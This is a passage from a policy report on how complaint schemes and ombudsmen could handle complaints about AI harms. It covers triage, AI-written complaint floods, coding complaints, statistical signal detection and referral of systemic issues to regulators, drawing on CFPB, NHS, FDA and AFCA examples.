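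The CFPB blames much of the growth on abuse. It points to credit repair firms that charge people to get bad entries off their reports, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, businesses that dispute accurate information, and AI tools that can act for a person. Differences between states give this some support. Georgia produced about one complaint for every 21 residents in 2025, and Vermont about one for every 460. It seems unlikely that credit bureaus make more than twenty times as many mistakes per person in Georgia, though people there may well have more trouble with their credit.

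The evidence on outright fraud is weaker. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, and one credit bureau made over 90% of those returns. People with a disputed entry often complain about all three bureaus, so this one probably applies the label much more freely than the other two. A channel that let companies decide which complaints were fraudulent would need to compare how often each company used the label.

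In 2026 the CFPB began requiring people who create an online account to verify both an e-mail address and a mobile phone number, and anyone complaining for someone else to say so. The notice telling people to dispute errors with the credit bureau first is part of the same effort. The CFPB is also exploring a way for companies to return complaints from users who appear to be abusing the process.

The CFPB has also redefined its backlog. The backlog used to include every complaint the CFPB had not yet dealt with, even those that had arrived a few minutes earlier. It now includes only complaints that have waited more than 30 days for the CFPB to act. This measure is more useful, but it leaves out the time the company takes to reply. A complaint could wait 29 days for a manual check and another 60 for the company's reply without ever counting as backlog. Such delays would be rare, since the CFPB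 sends most complaints to companies within a day, but they would affect the complaints that a person needs to read.

Consumer groups think the CFPB is deliberately making it harder to complain. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse and did not explain how it would tell abuse from a legitimate complaint. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026), a lawyer points out that the law that created the CFPB does not require people to go to a credit bureau first. The new warnings also appear before people file complaints about mortgages and debt collectors, where they may frighten people who have nothing to do with credit repair.

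Their best evidence comes from the credit bureaus. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with some relief other than money, such as a changed entry, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is about two in five of the complaints about them. Some of those entries may have been accurate, because US law requires a bureau to delete a disputed item it can't verify, and credit repair firms exploit this by disputing accurate entries and hoping that the lender won't answer in time. The bureaus also used different definitions of relief. Even so, a system full of spurious complaints would be unlikely to produce this many corrections, and the CFPB's own announcement calls the entries inaccurate.

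Both sides could be largely right. When a firm files thousands of identical disputes, some will be about real mistakes, and the people behind those may have paid the firm because complaining on their own had failed. A phone check does not separate valid disputes from invalid ones, because credit repair clients have phones and an honest complainant might not have a stable number.

### What can't wait in health and telecoms

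Ombudsmen in other fields ration their time more openly. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles unresolved complaints about the NHS in England, uses a six-level scale to grade the harm people describe. The lowest level covers annoyance that an apology would put right, and the highest covers devastating harms such as an avoidable death. The ombudsman stopped work on NHS complaints for about three months in 2020 so that hospitals could deal with the pandemic, and a long queue built up. From 2021, it no longer pursued most health complaints at the two lowest levels.

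Australia's Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman refers new complaints to the telecoms company first, and its staff spend time only on those that come back unsettled. The company normally has ten business days to settle a complaint, or two if it is urgent. Urgent complaints include those from people with a life-threatening illness who depend on their phone line, and from people facing disconnection.

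Ranking the four AI cases by severity gives a different order than ranking them by urgency. The cyclist in Miami Beach had the most serious physical injury, but a decision about who was at fault can wait several months if Waymo preserves its sensor data now. A tenant's loss may look minor on a scale built for hospitals, yet she needs help within days, before someone else signs the lease. An intimate deepfake is both severe and urgent. A business loses more money each week that customers can read a false search summary about it.

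An AI channel should therefore rank cases by how much harm a delay would cause, and use severity mainly to decide how deeply to investigate. Closing low-severity cases unread to save time would also lose information, because a mismatched name that one applicant can fix with an afternoon of phone calls may leave the next one without a home.

### Complaints written with AI

AI has made complaining much easier. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which AI seems to have increased the number or complexity of requests to a government service. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for the change. Ten of the cases involved complaints to regulators. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, who used a chatbot to write the text and did the rest themselves.

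Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blame AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The study can't show how much of the growth AI caused, and in some services the rise began before ChatGPT existed.

The UK's Housing Ombudsman shows how hard it is to be sure that chatbots are behind a rise in complaints. Complaints to it grew from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 last year, according to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. But two other developments would have raised complaints without any chatbot. Since October 2022, tenants have no longer had to go through a member of parliament or councillor, or wait eight weeks, before using the ombudsman. The death of a toddler from mould in a Rochdale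 flat also put bad housing on the front pages that November.

AI seems to be making complaints longer. An association of UK council lawyers says that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and the longest known one is about 200 pages, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a Guardian investigation. About half the e-mails to one MP's office involve AI to some degree. The UK's information regulator finds that AI-written requests for information are often repetitive and sometimes contain invented facts, so staff struggle to work out what the person wants. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025/26, only 5% above its previous peak.

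In Wales, Newport council describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports the same pattern in Rhondda Cynon Taf, where people are probably using AI to complain about care for adults and children.

Longer complaints cause a backlog even if no more people complain. If each complaint takes 20% longer, the office described earlier closes only 833 a month instead of 1,000, and 2,000 people are waiting at the end of a year. Capping the number of complaints each person may submit would not prevent this.

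However, a chatbot may be what enables someone who writes with difficulty to complain. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the CFPB from January 2022 to August 2024. By the end of that period, AI had helped to write about 18% of the text. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, around 20% compared with 17% elsewhere, an unusual pattern for a new technology. The study measured areas, not individuals, so the AI users in areas with fewer graduates might still be the better educated residents.

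A chatbot can find the right office, explain a refusal letter and put a grievance into the form an official expects. Carmen Arroyo could have used that help in 2016, when she was trying to find out which document would persuade CoreLogic to release her son's file. When complaining takes less effort, people also report problems they previously put up with. Schmitz and colleagues cite a phone app for reporting problems to the city of Boston, which raised the number of reports by 33%. Some of today's extra complaints probably reflect a higher reporting rate, which a channel for non-users needs.

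A complaint written by a chatbot may still cite a foreign court case or bury the one useful date in a long document. It can also replace the person's own account with fluent prose that contains less information. Some British public bodies have responded with word limits or fixed templates. A short form with separate questions would prevent most of the excess length and should also be easier for people who find writing hard, as long as the limit does not apply to attached evidence.

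### Letting software sort the queue

Wiltshire Council is considering AI to summarise long e-mails and draft first replies. The Financial Ombudsman Service has given all its staff an AI assistant but does not use AI to decide cases. Schmitz and colleagues found that in a quarter of their 84 cases, governments had responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, usually for one step of the work.

Software is an obvious way to sort complaints, but it might favour those that read well. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of linguistic profiling in AI decisions, includes a simple check for this. A model changed the facts of a bank complaint but kept its spelling mistakes and tone, for example by adding a documented error by the bank, making the problem the customer's own fault or multiplying every sum by ten. A sorting tool that works should react to changes like these, but not to corrected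 spelling alone.

A channel for complaints about AI could run both checks on its own tool before using it and every few months afterwards. People should also read a random sample of the complaints that the tool ranks last, because a complaint it ranks wrongly could otherwise go unread.

### What each way of coping costs a non-user

Hiring *more staff* requires the least effort from the person complaining, but it is slow and someone has to pay for it. In a scheme funded by case fees, a small landlord might pay several hundred pounds because a tenant disputed a report that the landlord did not write. The scheme also has to keep paying the extra staff after the surge ends, as the two-year recovery in the opening example shows. The Financial Ombudsman Service partly avoids this by using contractors. Last year it had an average of 642 contractors alongside about 2,500 employees.

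Schmitz and colleagues found that fees and similar obstacles are the fastest response to introduce, but they deter poorer people most. Even a £20 fee would be a bad idea for non-users, who never chose to deal with the company and may expect nothing back except a corrected record. Charging commercial representatives is more defensible if the scheme monitors whether this stops people from complaining.

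*Identity checks* stop one person from submitting thousands of complaints under made-up names, but they are awkward for a teenager who does not want her parents to see a text message about a deepfake, and for anyone sharing a phone with an abusive partner. The channel does not need proof of identity to record that a tool has produced a nude image of a schoolgirl, so it could postpone the check until proof is needed, before it releases someone's file or pays them money.

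*Triage* means sorting cases by need, so some people wait longer than others. That is acceptable if the order is public and each person learns roughly how long their case will take. It becomes unfair when a steady supply of urgent cases keeps the others from ever being handled. A simple safeguard is a maximum wait, after which even a minor complaint moves to the front.

*Test cases* can answer a question that thousands of people share. The office picks one complaint, decides it carefully and applies the answer to the rest. Everyone may have to wait while the lawyers argue, as in motor finance. A company can also settle the chosen case to avoid a ruling, as Meta settled with Robby Starbuck before anyone had examined what went wrong. An AI scheme should be able to decide the shared question even after the person who raised it has accepted an offer.

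Grouping complaints saves the most time when one system has harmed many people. Suppose 300 tenants complain about the same screening tool. At ten hours per case, investigating them separately would take 3,000 hours. Spending 200 hours on the tool and then three on each tenant's circumstances would take 1,100. But people with unusual problems may wait longer. Arroyo's request was the first of its kind that CoreLogic had received, so a scheme that always worked on the largest group first would have reached her last. Setting aside some investigators for cases that fit no group would help.

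Grouping complaints can also warn a developer long before it produces any remedies. A clerk can record the tool, the date and the type of error within minutes of a complaint arriving, or as soon as the landlord has named the tool. If ten complaints about the same tool arrive in a fortnight and join a queue of 2.4 months, the clerk's records allow the channel to tell the developer in the third week that ten people have reported the same fault and that none of the complaints has been investigated yet. Without those records, the developer would hear nothing for at least 2.4 months, until investigators opened the files.

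The motor finance queue shows that a regulator can act before individual cases end. When the FCA said in March 2025 that it was planning to consult on a compensation scheme, tens of thousands of complaints about the commissions were stuck at the ombudsman, and the people who made them were still waiting a year later.

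## Finding a pattern in complaints

Ten complaints about one screening tool in two weeks might mean the tool has a fault, or they might be normal for a tool that screens a million people a year. To tell the difference, an office has to classify each complaint, remove duplicates, compare the count with the number of people the tool affects, work out what count would be normal, and investigate anything that stands out.

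Offices that settle individual cases tend to neglect looking for patterns across them. *Learning from complaints in healthcare*, a review that also drew on patients and front-line experts, suggests that attempts to improve care after complaints seldom go beyond "putting out fires".

### Coding each complaint

Coding turns a letter into a few standard entries that a computer can count. For a complaint about AI, these should include the system, its version, the type of error, the harm, the setting (such as housing or hiring), and the dates of the event and the complaint.

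Carmen Arroyo's complaint about CrimSAFE would be easy to code except for the type of error, which depends on whether a court had already dismissed the charge against her son. A clerk can't determine this on the first day, so the list of error types needs a broader code, such as "disputed criminal record", which an investigator can refine later.

A fault in a new software version is harder to see if an office pools complaints from before and after the update. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices authorised in the US had received new software versions. Complainants will hardly ever know the version, but the office can work it out from the date if the developer supplies its update history.

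AI complaint channels could copy a method tested on hospital complaints. Gillespie and Reader (2016), in *The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*, developed a way to code patients' complaints and checked its reliability. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* applied it to 641 complaints from 16 hospitals. The researchers put each issue into one of seven categories, such as safety, communication or listening, and recorded the stage of care and a severity from 1 to 3. They also gave each complaint a harm score from 0 (none mentioned) to 5 (catastrophic). One of them coded a quarter of the complaints a second time to check that two people would code the same complaint the same way.

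Recording the stage as well as the problem makes the codes much more useful. Gillespie and Reader (2018) used the tool on 1,110 complaints from across England and looked for "hot spots", the combinations of stage and problem where patients reported harm or near misses. They also looked for "blind spots", parts of care that are difficult to monitor in other ways. For example, a hospital's own records seldom show that nobody listened to a worried relative. For tenant screening, the stages might be collecting the data, matching it to a person, scoring, the landlord's decision and any appeal. If serious harm clustered at the matching stage, an investigator could start there.

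Coding lists that predate AI fit it badly. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes researchers who had to pick out reports about AI medical devices by hand, because the standard device names include no codes for AI and automated text analysis was not accurate enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives people reporting device problems a long list of problem codes. Its data service, openFDA, shows 13,293 device reports from June to October 2026 under "no appropriate term available", compared with 10,231 under "computer software problem". An AI channel will need an "other" code too, and somebody should read those complaints every week, because a new kind of fault will probably turn up there first.

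### Counting each event once

A rejected tenant may write to the landlord, the screening company and the ombudsman about the same refusal. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much repetition there can be. The researchers searched the websites of regulators in 18 European countries for manufacturers' safety notices about 903 AI devices and found 909 notices. Only 686 were about the device itself, and removing duplicates left 179.

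The opposite mistake is to count many events as one. The FDA lets some manufacturers put several events into one summary report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of these reports in *The BMJ*. In 11% of them, the manufacturer wrongly stated that there was only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. In 38%, the manufacturer chose "insufficient information" as the device problem, so nobody could code those reports properly.

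A channel for AI complaints can match them by the date of the decision, the address of the flat or the reference number on the screening report. For deepfakes, it could compare digital fingerprints of the images without needing the name of the person shown. It should link duplicates rather than delete them, because the letter to the landlord may include a detail missing from the letter to the ombudsman.

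### Complaints per 10,000 of what?

Raw complaint counts make popular products look dangerous. Australia's telecoms regulator, ACMA, therefore calculates each company's quarterly complaints per 10,000 services it supplies. From April to June 2026, the average was 39. Starlink had 2 and TPG Internet had 76.

These rates rely on complaints that the companies record themselves, so a company that is hard to reach could look good. ACMA publishes a useful check, the number of complaints that go on to the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman as a share of those made to the company. The average was 6.6%. Skymesh, an internet provider, recorded only 12 complaints per 10,000 services, but its share was 90%. A year earlier it was 115%, meaning that more complaints reached the ombudsman than Skymesh had recorded. Skymesh may miss complaints, or its few unhappy customers may be unusually persistent.

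Rates for small companies also fluctuate widely. More Telecom's rate for landline and broadband services outside the national broadband network rose from 39 to 195 in one quarter, but ACMA warns that some companies in that ranking have fewer than 10,000 such services. If complaints about a company with 500 services rose from two to ten, its rate would rise from 40 to 200.

For most AI systems, there is no public count of uses to divide the number of complaints by. *From model failure to system harm* notes that research on healthcare AI has not produced any estimate of harm based on a known number of uses. In tenant screening, each company knows how many reports it sells, but a regulator usually doesn't. When people run a downloaded image tool on their own computers, no one counts the pictures they make.

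The right unit also varies by case. For a screening tool it is the number of people screened, and for a false search summary it is the number of times the summary appeared. For a driverless car the obvious choice is miles driven, although a mile on an empty motorway exposes far fewer pedestrians than a mile in Miami Beach.

Several sources could supply the missing numbers. Screening companies that charge per report already count their reports for invoices. The logs that the EU's AI Act will require from December 2027 could provide totals for high-risk systems. A regulator could require developers to report monthly totals by version, in confidence if necessary. These totals don't have to be exact. If a company's figure is 20% too high, the complaint rate comes out about 17% too low, which would hardly hide a fault that multiplies complaints by five.

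### Comparing the mix of complaints

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. They instead compare how often different reactions appear in the reports for different drugs, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. The simplest version, the *proportional reporting ratio*, is the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

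The method works equally well for complaints about AI:

| | Mistaken identity | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under review | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other systems | c = 100 | d = 4,900 | 5,000 |

The ratio is a/(a + b) divided by c/(c + d). Here 30/200 is 0.15 and 100/5,000 is 0.02, so the ratio is 7.5.

Chance is unlikely to explain a ratio this large, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.1 to 11. With only 20 complaints about the system, three of them about mistaken identity, the ratio would still be 7.5, but the interval would be wider, from 2.6 to 22. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate a ratio of at least 2 if it is based on at least three reports and passes a statistical test.

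A ratio of 7.5 does not mean that the system confuses people 7.5 times as often as other systems do. Suppose it screened ten million people and the others screened five million between them. It would have 3 complaints of mistaken identity per million people screened, while the others would have 20. It would be the safer choice on this measure, and its ratio would be high only because people rarely complain about it for other reasons.

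Unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If the same system drew another 400 complaints about slow replies, the share about mistaken identity would fall to 30 out of 600 and the ratio to 2.5, although just as many people had been confused with someone else. And if every screening tool confused people equally often, the ratio would be 1 for all of them, so the method can't find a fault that the whole industry shares.

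Careless coding also lowers the ratio. If clerks wrongly file 2% of complaints about other problems under mistaken identity, the ratio drops from 7.5 to about 4.2, because the errors nearly double the small number of mistaken-identity complaints about other systems. An office should compare a tenant-screening tool with other screening tools, since mistaken identity would always seem unusually common beside complaints about deepfake apps.

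### When an alarm would sound

How soon an office notices a fault depends heavily on the reporting rate, which is low for side effects of drugs. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Severity does not reliably raise the rate. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. But one Australian centre reported 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so the rate can be much higher where staff are in the habit of reporting.

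Many of those reports depend on health professionals, who know what the patient took and where to send the form. Rejected tenants don't know which software screened them or where to complain, so their reporting rate is probably lower. The example below uses a rate of 2% and then 0.2%.

Suppose a tool screens 50,000 people a month and wrongly rejects 100 of them. An update then raises that number to 500. If 2% of the people wrongly rejected complain, average monthly complaints rise from two to ten.

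The office needs a threshold that an ordinary month will rarely reach. If people complain independently of one another, the number of complaints in a month follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k complaints is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, where λ is the monthly average. If the average is normally two, an alarm set at six complaints will sound by chance in 1.7% of months. If the average rises to ten, the alarm will sound in 93% of months, so the office would probably catch the fault within a month of the update.

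If the same complaints are split evenly among ten offices that don't share their records, each office receives an average of one complaint in a bad month, and an alarm set at two catches the fault only 26% of the time. The chance that at least one office catches it is 95%, higher than for the single office, but the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a normal month rises to 16%. If the offices raise their thresholds to three to reduce false alarms, the chance that any of them catches the fault drops to 57%.

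| Reporting rate | Who receives the complaints | Alarm at | False alarm in a normal month | Fault caught in a bad month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | One office | 6 | 1.7% | 93% |
| 2% | Ten offices | 2 each | 16% | 95% |
| 2% | Ten offices | 3 each | 1.1% | 57% |
| 0.2% | One office | 2 | 1.8% | 26% |
| 0.2% | Ten offices | 2 each | 0.2% | 5% |

At a 0.2% reporting rate, even the single office is slow to detect the fault. It gets an average of one complaint every five months before the update and one a month afterwards. If two complaints in a month trigger an alarm, the office takes almost four months on average to notice the fault, and by then the tool has wrongly rejected about 1,900 people. An alarm set at five complaints over six months would catch the fault 71% of the time, with a false alarm in under 1% of normal periods, but by the end of the six months the tool would have wrongly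 rejected 3,000 people. Ten separate offices would almost certainly miss the fault in any given month.

These figures overstate the office's ability to detect a fault, for three reasons. First, they leave out people whom the tool rejected correctly but who complain anyway. Suppose there are 10,000 such people a month and one in a thousand complains. The office now receives, on average, 12 complaints in a normal month and 20 in a month with the fault. An alarm set at 20 complaints has a false alarm rate of about 2%, similar to before, but catches the fault only 53% of the time. Coding complaints well can recover much of this loss if the new fault has a recognisable type, such as matching applicants to someone else's record.

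The second problem is duplicate complaints. If every complainant writes twice and nobody links the letters, three people are enough to trigger an alarm meant to require six, and the alarm goes off in 32% of normal months.

Finally, false alarms add up as the office watches more tools for longer. A 1.7% chance of a false alarm each month becomes an 18% chance of at least one over a year. If the office tracks 100 tools and 20 types of error, and each combination normally brings two complaints a month, it should expect about 33 false alarms every month. It would have to raise its thresholds or do a quick check before starting a full investigation.

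### Faults that harm one group

Some faults barely change the total number of complaints. A hiring tool that starts to reject older applicants more often and younger ones less often may produce as many complaints as before. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the complaints with its share of the people the system handles.

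Suppose people over 60 are 10% of applicants but 20% of complainants, so they appear twice as often as expected. They may just be more likely to complain. If the office assumes that they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrongful rejection as the average applicant, it can divide 2 by 1.25 to estimate that their risk of wrongful rejection is at least 1.6 times the average. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption, because the office can't tell from complaints alone how readily each group complains.

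Dai and colleagues tested the idea on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They went through the reports in order of arrival and checked after each one whether any of 29 groups by age and sex was over-represented, correcting for testing so many groups at once. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports depending on the test and threshold. That would have been between late February and late April 2021. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. A real office would have had to learn that from another source, such as doctors' early case reports.

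Their second experiment was closer to the situation of a rejected tenant. They took about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019 and simulated which of them would complain, to find groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. With their preferred test, a low threshold for over-representation triggered an alarm after about 400 to 640 complaints on average. A stricter threshold required 4,600 to 16,400 complaints, which a channel for tenants might never receive about one tool. They suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it as complaints accumulate.

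This method still requires demographic data on the people the system handles. US mortgage lenders have to report the race, sex and age of applicants, but no similar public record exists for rental applicants. The channel would also have to ask complainants for the same details. The vaccine reports did not include race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues could not test for racial or ethnic differences.

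### What earlier complaints predict

An office can also use past complaints to decide whom to watch. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 complaints that patients made to health ombudsmen in Australia from 2000 to 2011. In that data, 3% of doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter.

The number of earlier complaints strongly predicted new ones. Compared with a doctor who had one complaint, a doctor with two had nearly twice the risk of another, a doctor with five had six times the risk, and a doctor with ten or more had about 30 times the risk. After a third complaint, the chance of a fourth within a year was 38%. After a tenth, another complaint within a year was almost certain.

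The ombudsmen generally did not rule on who was right, so these predictions include complaints that may have been unfounded. The results were very similar when the analysis included only complaints about relatively serious matters. When an AI channel looks for patterns, it should therefore count complaints that it closed without a finding or that a company settled. If it counted only those it upheld, a developer could keep complaints off its record by settling them early.

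But a product can attract complaints because of the work it does. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, a later Australian study of many health professions, found 41.3 complaints per 1,000 years of practice for men and 8.8 for women. After the researchers adjusted for working hours, profession, age and location, the men's risk was only 1.5 times the women's. Much of the original gap presumably arose because more men worked in fields that draw many complaints, such as surgery. Similarly, a tenant-screening tool used mainly in cities with few vacant flats may draw more complaints than an equally accurate tool elsewhere, because losing a flat matters more there.

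### What reports on medical AI have revealed

The FDA's database of device reports is the closest thing to a large trial of these methods on AI, and the results so far are discouraging. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI.

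Those few devices aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the devices' manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody can compare safety without knowing how often each device is used. One of the devices, a blood glucose monitor, had 275 reports, but many described mistakes by users, such as a man using expired test strips. Both deaths in the data appeared in reports about this monitor, with no indication that the device was involved in either. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described it failing to send emergency alerts.

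The reports also leave out the details that would help most. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional. Without dates, no one can tell whether problems began after a software update.

A rise in complaints after a product adds AI can signal that the AI is causing harm, but it proves little on its own. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes TruDi, a navigation system that helps surgeons locate their instruments during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 in the four or so years afterwards, roughly nine times as many a year. Two patients who had strokes are suing and blame the AI.

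TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replies that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. This objection is fair because the FDA's data don't include the number of operations, and the agency sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Surgeons might also have been quicker to report problems with a new AI feature. Still, sales would have had to grow enormously to explain a ninefold rise, so a regulator should ask for the number of operations before and after the change.

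Few of the reports mention the AI. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them referred to software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may concern a part such as a cable or a battery, but some may involve the AI without the person who filed the report knowing it.

A lack of reports does not show that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for only 36 devices, about 5% of those the FDA had cleared by July 2023. In the study by Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those had no matching report in the American or European database. Reports were still somewhat informative, since half of the 16 devices in both databases had been recalled, compared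 with under 3% of those in neither.

Some faults would stay hidden even if everyone complained. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single patient can prove the estimate wrong, because someone with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. A prospective tenant who is scored as likely to miss rent is in a worse position, because the landlord turns her down and she never gets to show that she would have paid. Complaints are much better at exposing wrong facts, such as another person's criminal record in an applicant's file, than wrong predictions.

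### Publicity, silence and organised filing

The alarm in the screening example assumes a constant reporting rate, but news coverage can change that rate suddenly. In September 2025, hundreds of emergency calls failed during an outage of almost 14 hours at the Australian telephone company Optus. *Triple-zero outages and changes trigger more complaints* (Dudley-Nicholson) reports that complaints about emergency calls then rose between October and December. According to the ombudsman, Cynthia Gebert, some were about calls that had failed months earlier.

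If an office counted these complaints by the date they arrived, the problem would appear to start in October. Some of the calls failed before the outage, so the office needs to record the date of the failed call as well. The publicity made the problem look new, but without it people might never have reported the earlier failures. An office could also publicize a problem itself, by announcing that it has received several complaints about a tool and asking others to come forward. It would then have to treat the extra complaints as leads to investigate, not as proof that the fault is spreading.

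Differences in who complains also distort the picture, but less obviously. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 100 people in each of two cities. In one, a tenants' group tells people where to complain, and four do. The other has no such group, and only one person complains. Going by these complaints, the office might send its investigators to the wrong place. It could check by comparing the two cities' complaints about other tools, which should show a similar gap if the tenants' group is the cause.

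The CFPB blames organised filing for much of the growth in its complaints. Organised filing raises the count suddenly, and it is hard to know how many of the complaints to believe. A company could invent complaints about a competitor's product, but if a tenants' union submits 40 nearly identical letters, they may well describe 40 real rejections.

If an office receives a batch of identically worded letters, it should test for a pattern in the complaints with and without them. If the pattern disappears without them, the office can pick ten of the letters at random and ask the landlords whether they rejected those people on those dates. Identical wording matters little if the rejections are real, but the office should count the letters as evidence from one source when it estimates how common the fault is.

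### Checking a signal

An investigator who receives a signal should first read the complaints. If six people say that a tool gave them someone else's criminal record, and all six have common surnames, the shared detail is more informative than the number of complaints. The investigator should then compare the dates of the events with those of the tool's updates, any news coverage and changes in the number of people screened. If the developer has kept the old version, it can run the old and new versions on the same applications and see which decisions change.

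The most direct check is to look at people who did not complain. In the screening example, about 1% of all rejections were wrongful before the update and almost 5% afterwards. An investigator who examined 200 randomly chosen rejections would expect to find about two wrongful ones before the update and nine or ten after it. That is nearly the same evidence as a month of complaints at a 2% reporting rate, and it does not depend on who knew how to complain. The check requires the landlords' files, the correct court records and perhaps an hour or two per case. That is too much work to do for every tool every month, but not for one that has already set off an alarm.

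## Passing findings to developers and regulators

An office that finds a pattern in complaints usually can't fix the software behind it, so it has to tell the developer, a regulator or another company that can limit the damage. Complaint schemes in Australia, Britain and the United States do this differently.

### Australia's duty to report

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) must identify systemic issues in the complaints it receives and report them to regulators. It looks for several people complaining about the same thing, or a sudden rise in complaints. A single complaint can also be enough, for example if a firm has misread a contract that many customers signed. Acting on a single complaint would help in cases like Carmen Arroyo's, which was the first of its kind and would not have been detected by counting complaints.

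AFCA takes the issue to the firm and investigates what caused it and who else it affected. It reports the issue to the responsible regulator, often the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), and keeps working with the firm until the firm has fixed the fault and compensated people. If ASIC is already acting to get the same result, AFCA stops. Otherwise it tells the regulator how the matter ended.

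AFCA referred 225 of these investigations to firms in the year to June 2024, and 159,051 consumers received A$44.7 million as a result, according to AFCA's *Annual Review*. Refunds in the second half of that year came to only A$4.3 million, so a few large cases probably made up most of the total. AFCA's *Systemic Issues Insights Report* (2026) covers January to June 2025, when AFCA carried out 86 detailed investigations and reported 50 systemic issues. These affected 342,194 consumers and small businesses, who received A$3.4 million in total, or about A$10 each, though some needed a corrected credit file more than money.

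Most of the people helped by the Australian Financial Complaints Authority's (AFCA) work on systemic issues have never complained to it. Since opening in 2018, AFCA has handled around 570,000 complaints, while its systemic work has returned A$392 million to 5.4 million people, according to Broker News' *AFCA complaints top 100,000 as advice and insurance issues grow*. That is more than nine people for every complaint. A scheme for AI harms could not expect the same ratio, because a bank knows who its customers are and can pay them, whereas the maker of an image tool may not know whose photographs people have uploaded.

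Australian borrowers in financial difficulty can ask for easier repayments, and the lender has to consider each request. In a case from early 2025, a lender that AFCA does not name had a system that automatically sent refusal letters when a request had the wrong status code, sometimes before anyone had assessed the request or tried to contact the customer. After AFCA began investigating, the lender found it had sent 228 wrong refusals between 2022 and 2024. It contacted the customers, reconsidered requests where appropriate, promised to refund fees caused by the error, and added checks to its system. AFCA treated the issue as resolved, provided the lender finished this work.

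Not every firm cooperates. One insurer kept an outdated definition of "heart attack" in a policy and refused to change it or compensate anyone, according to Riskinfo's *AFCA flags systemic industry failures* (2026). AFCA reported the insurer to the regulators, who can decide whether to act. A duty to report is therefore most useful where a regulator has the power and the will to follow up. No clear rule in the EU's AI Act forbids a false search summary, so a report about one might go to an authority that could do nothing with it.

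### Referral and joint reviews in Britain

In March 2026 the British government promised a law requiring the Financial Ombudsman Service to consult the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) when the FCA's rules might be ambiguous or an issue might have implications across the industry. *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution* explains that the ombudsman had acted as a "quasi-regulator" in a small but significant minority of cases, which made firms uncertain about the rules. The requirement is therefore partly a way to restrain the ombudsman, whereas the Australian Financial Complaints Authority's referral duty exists mainly to protect consumers.

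By August, the Financial Ombudsman Service was describing a slightly looser version of the mechanism. The Service would have to tell the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) about issues with significant implications for the sector, and ask for the FCA's view where the rules were ambiguous. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which contains the mechanism, was still going through Parliament.

Referral could produce one clear answer for thousands of similar complaints, but the people who complained might have to wait for it, as they did with motor finance. The government also wants the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly whenever it met the relevant FCA rules. Copying that for AI would be a mistake while AI rules have so many gaps. An ombudsman who could not criticise a company for harm that no rule covers would be unable to pass on the findings lawmakers most need.

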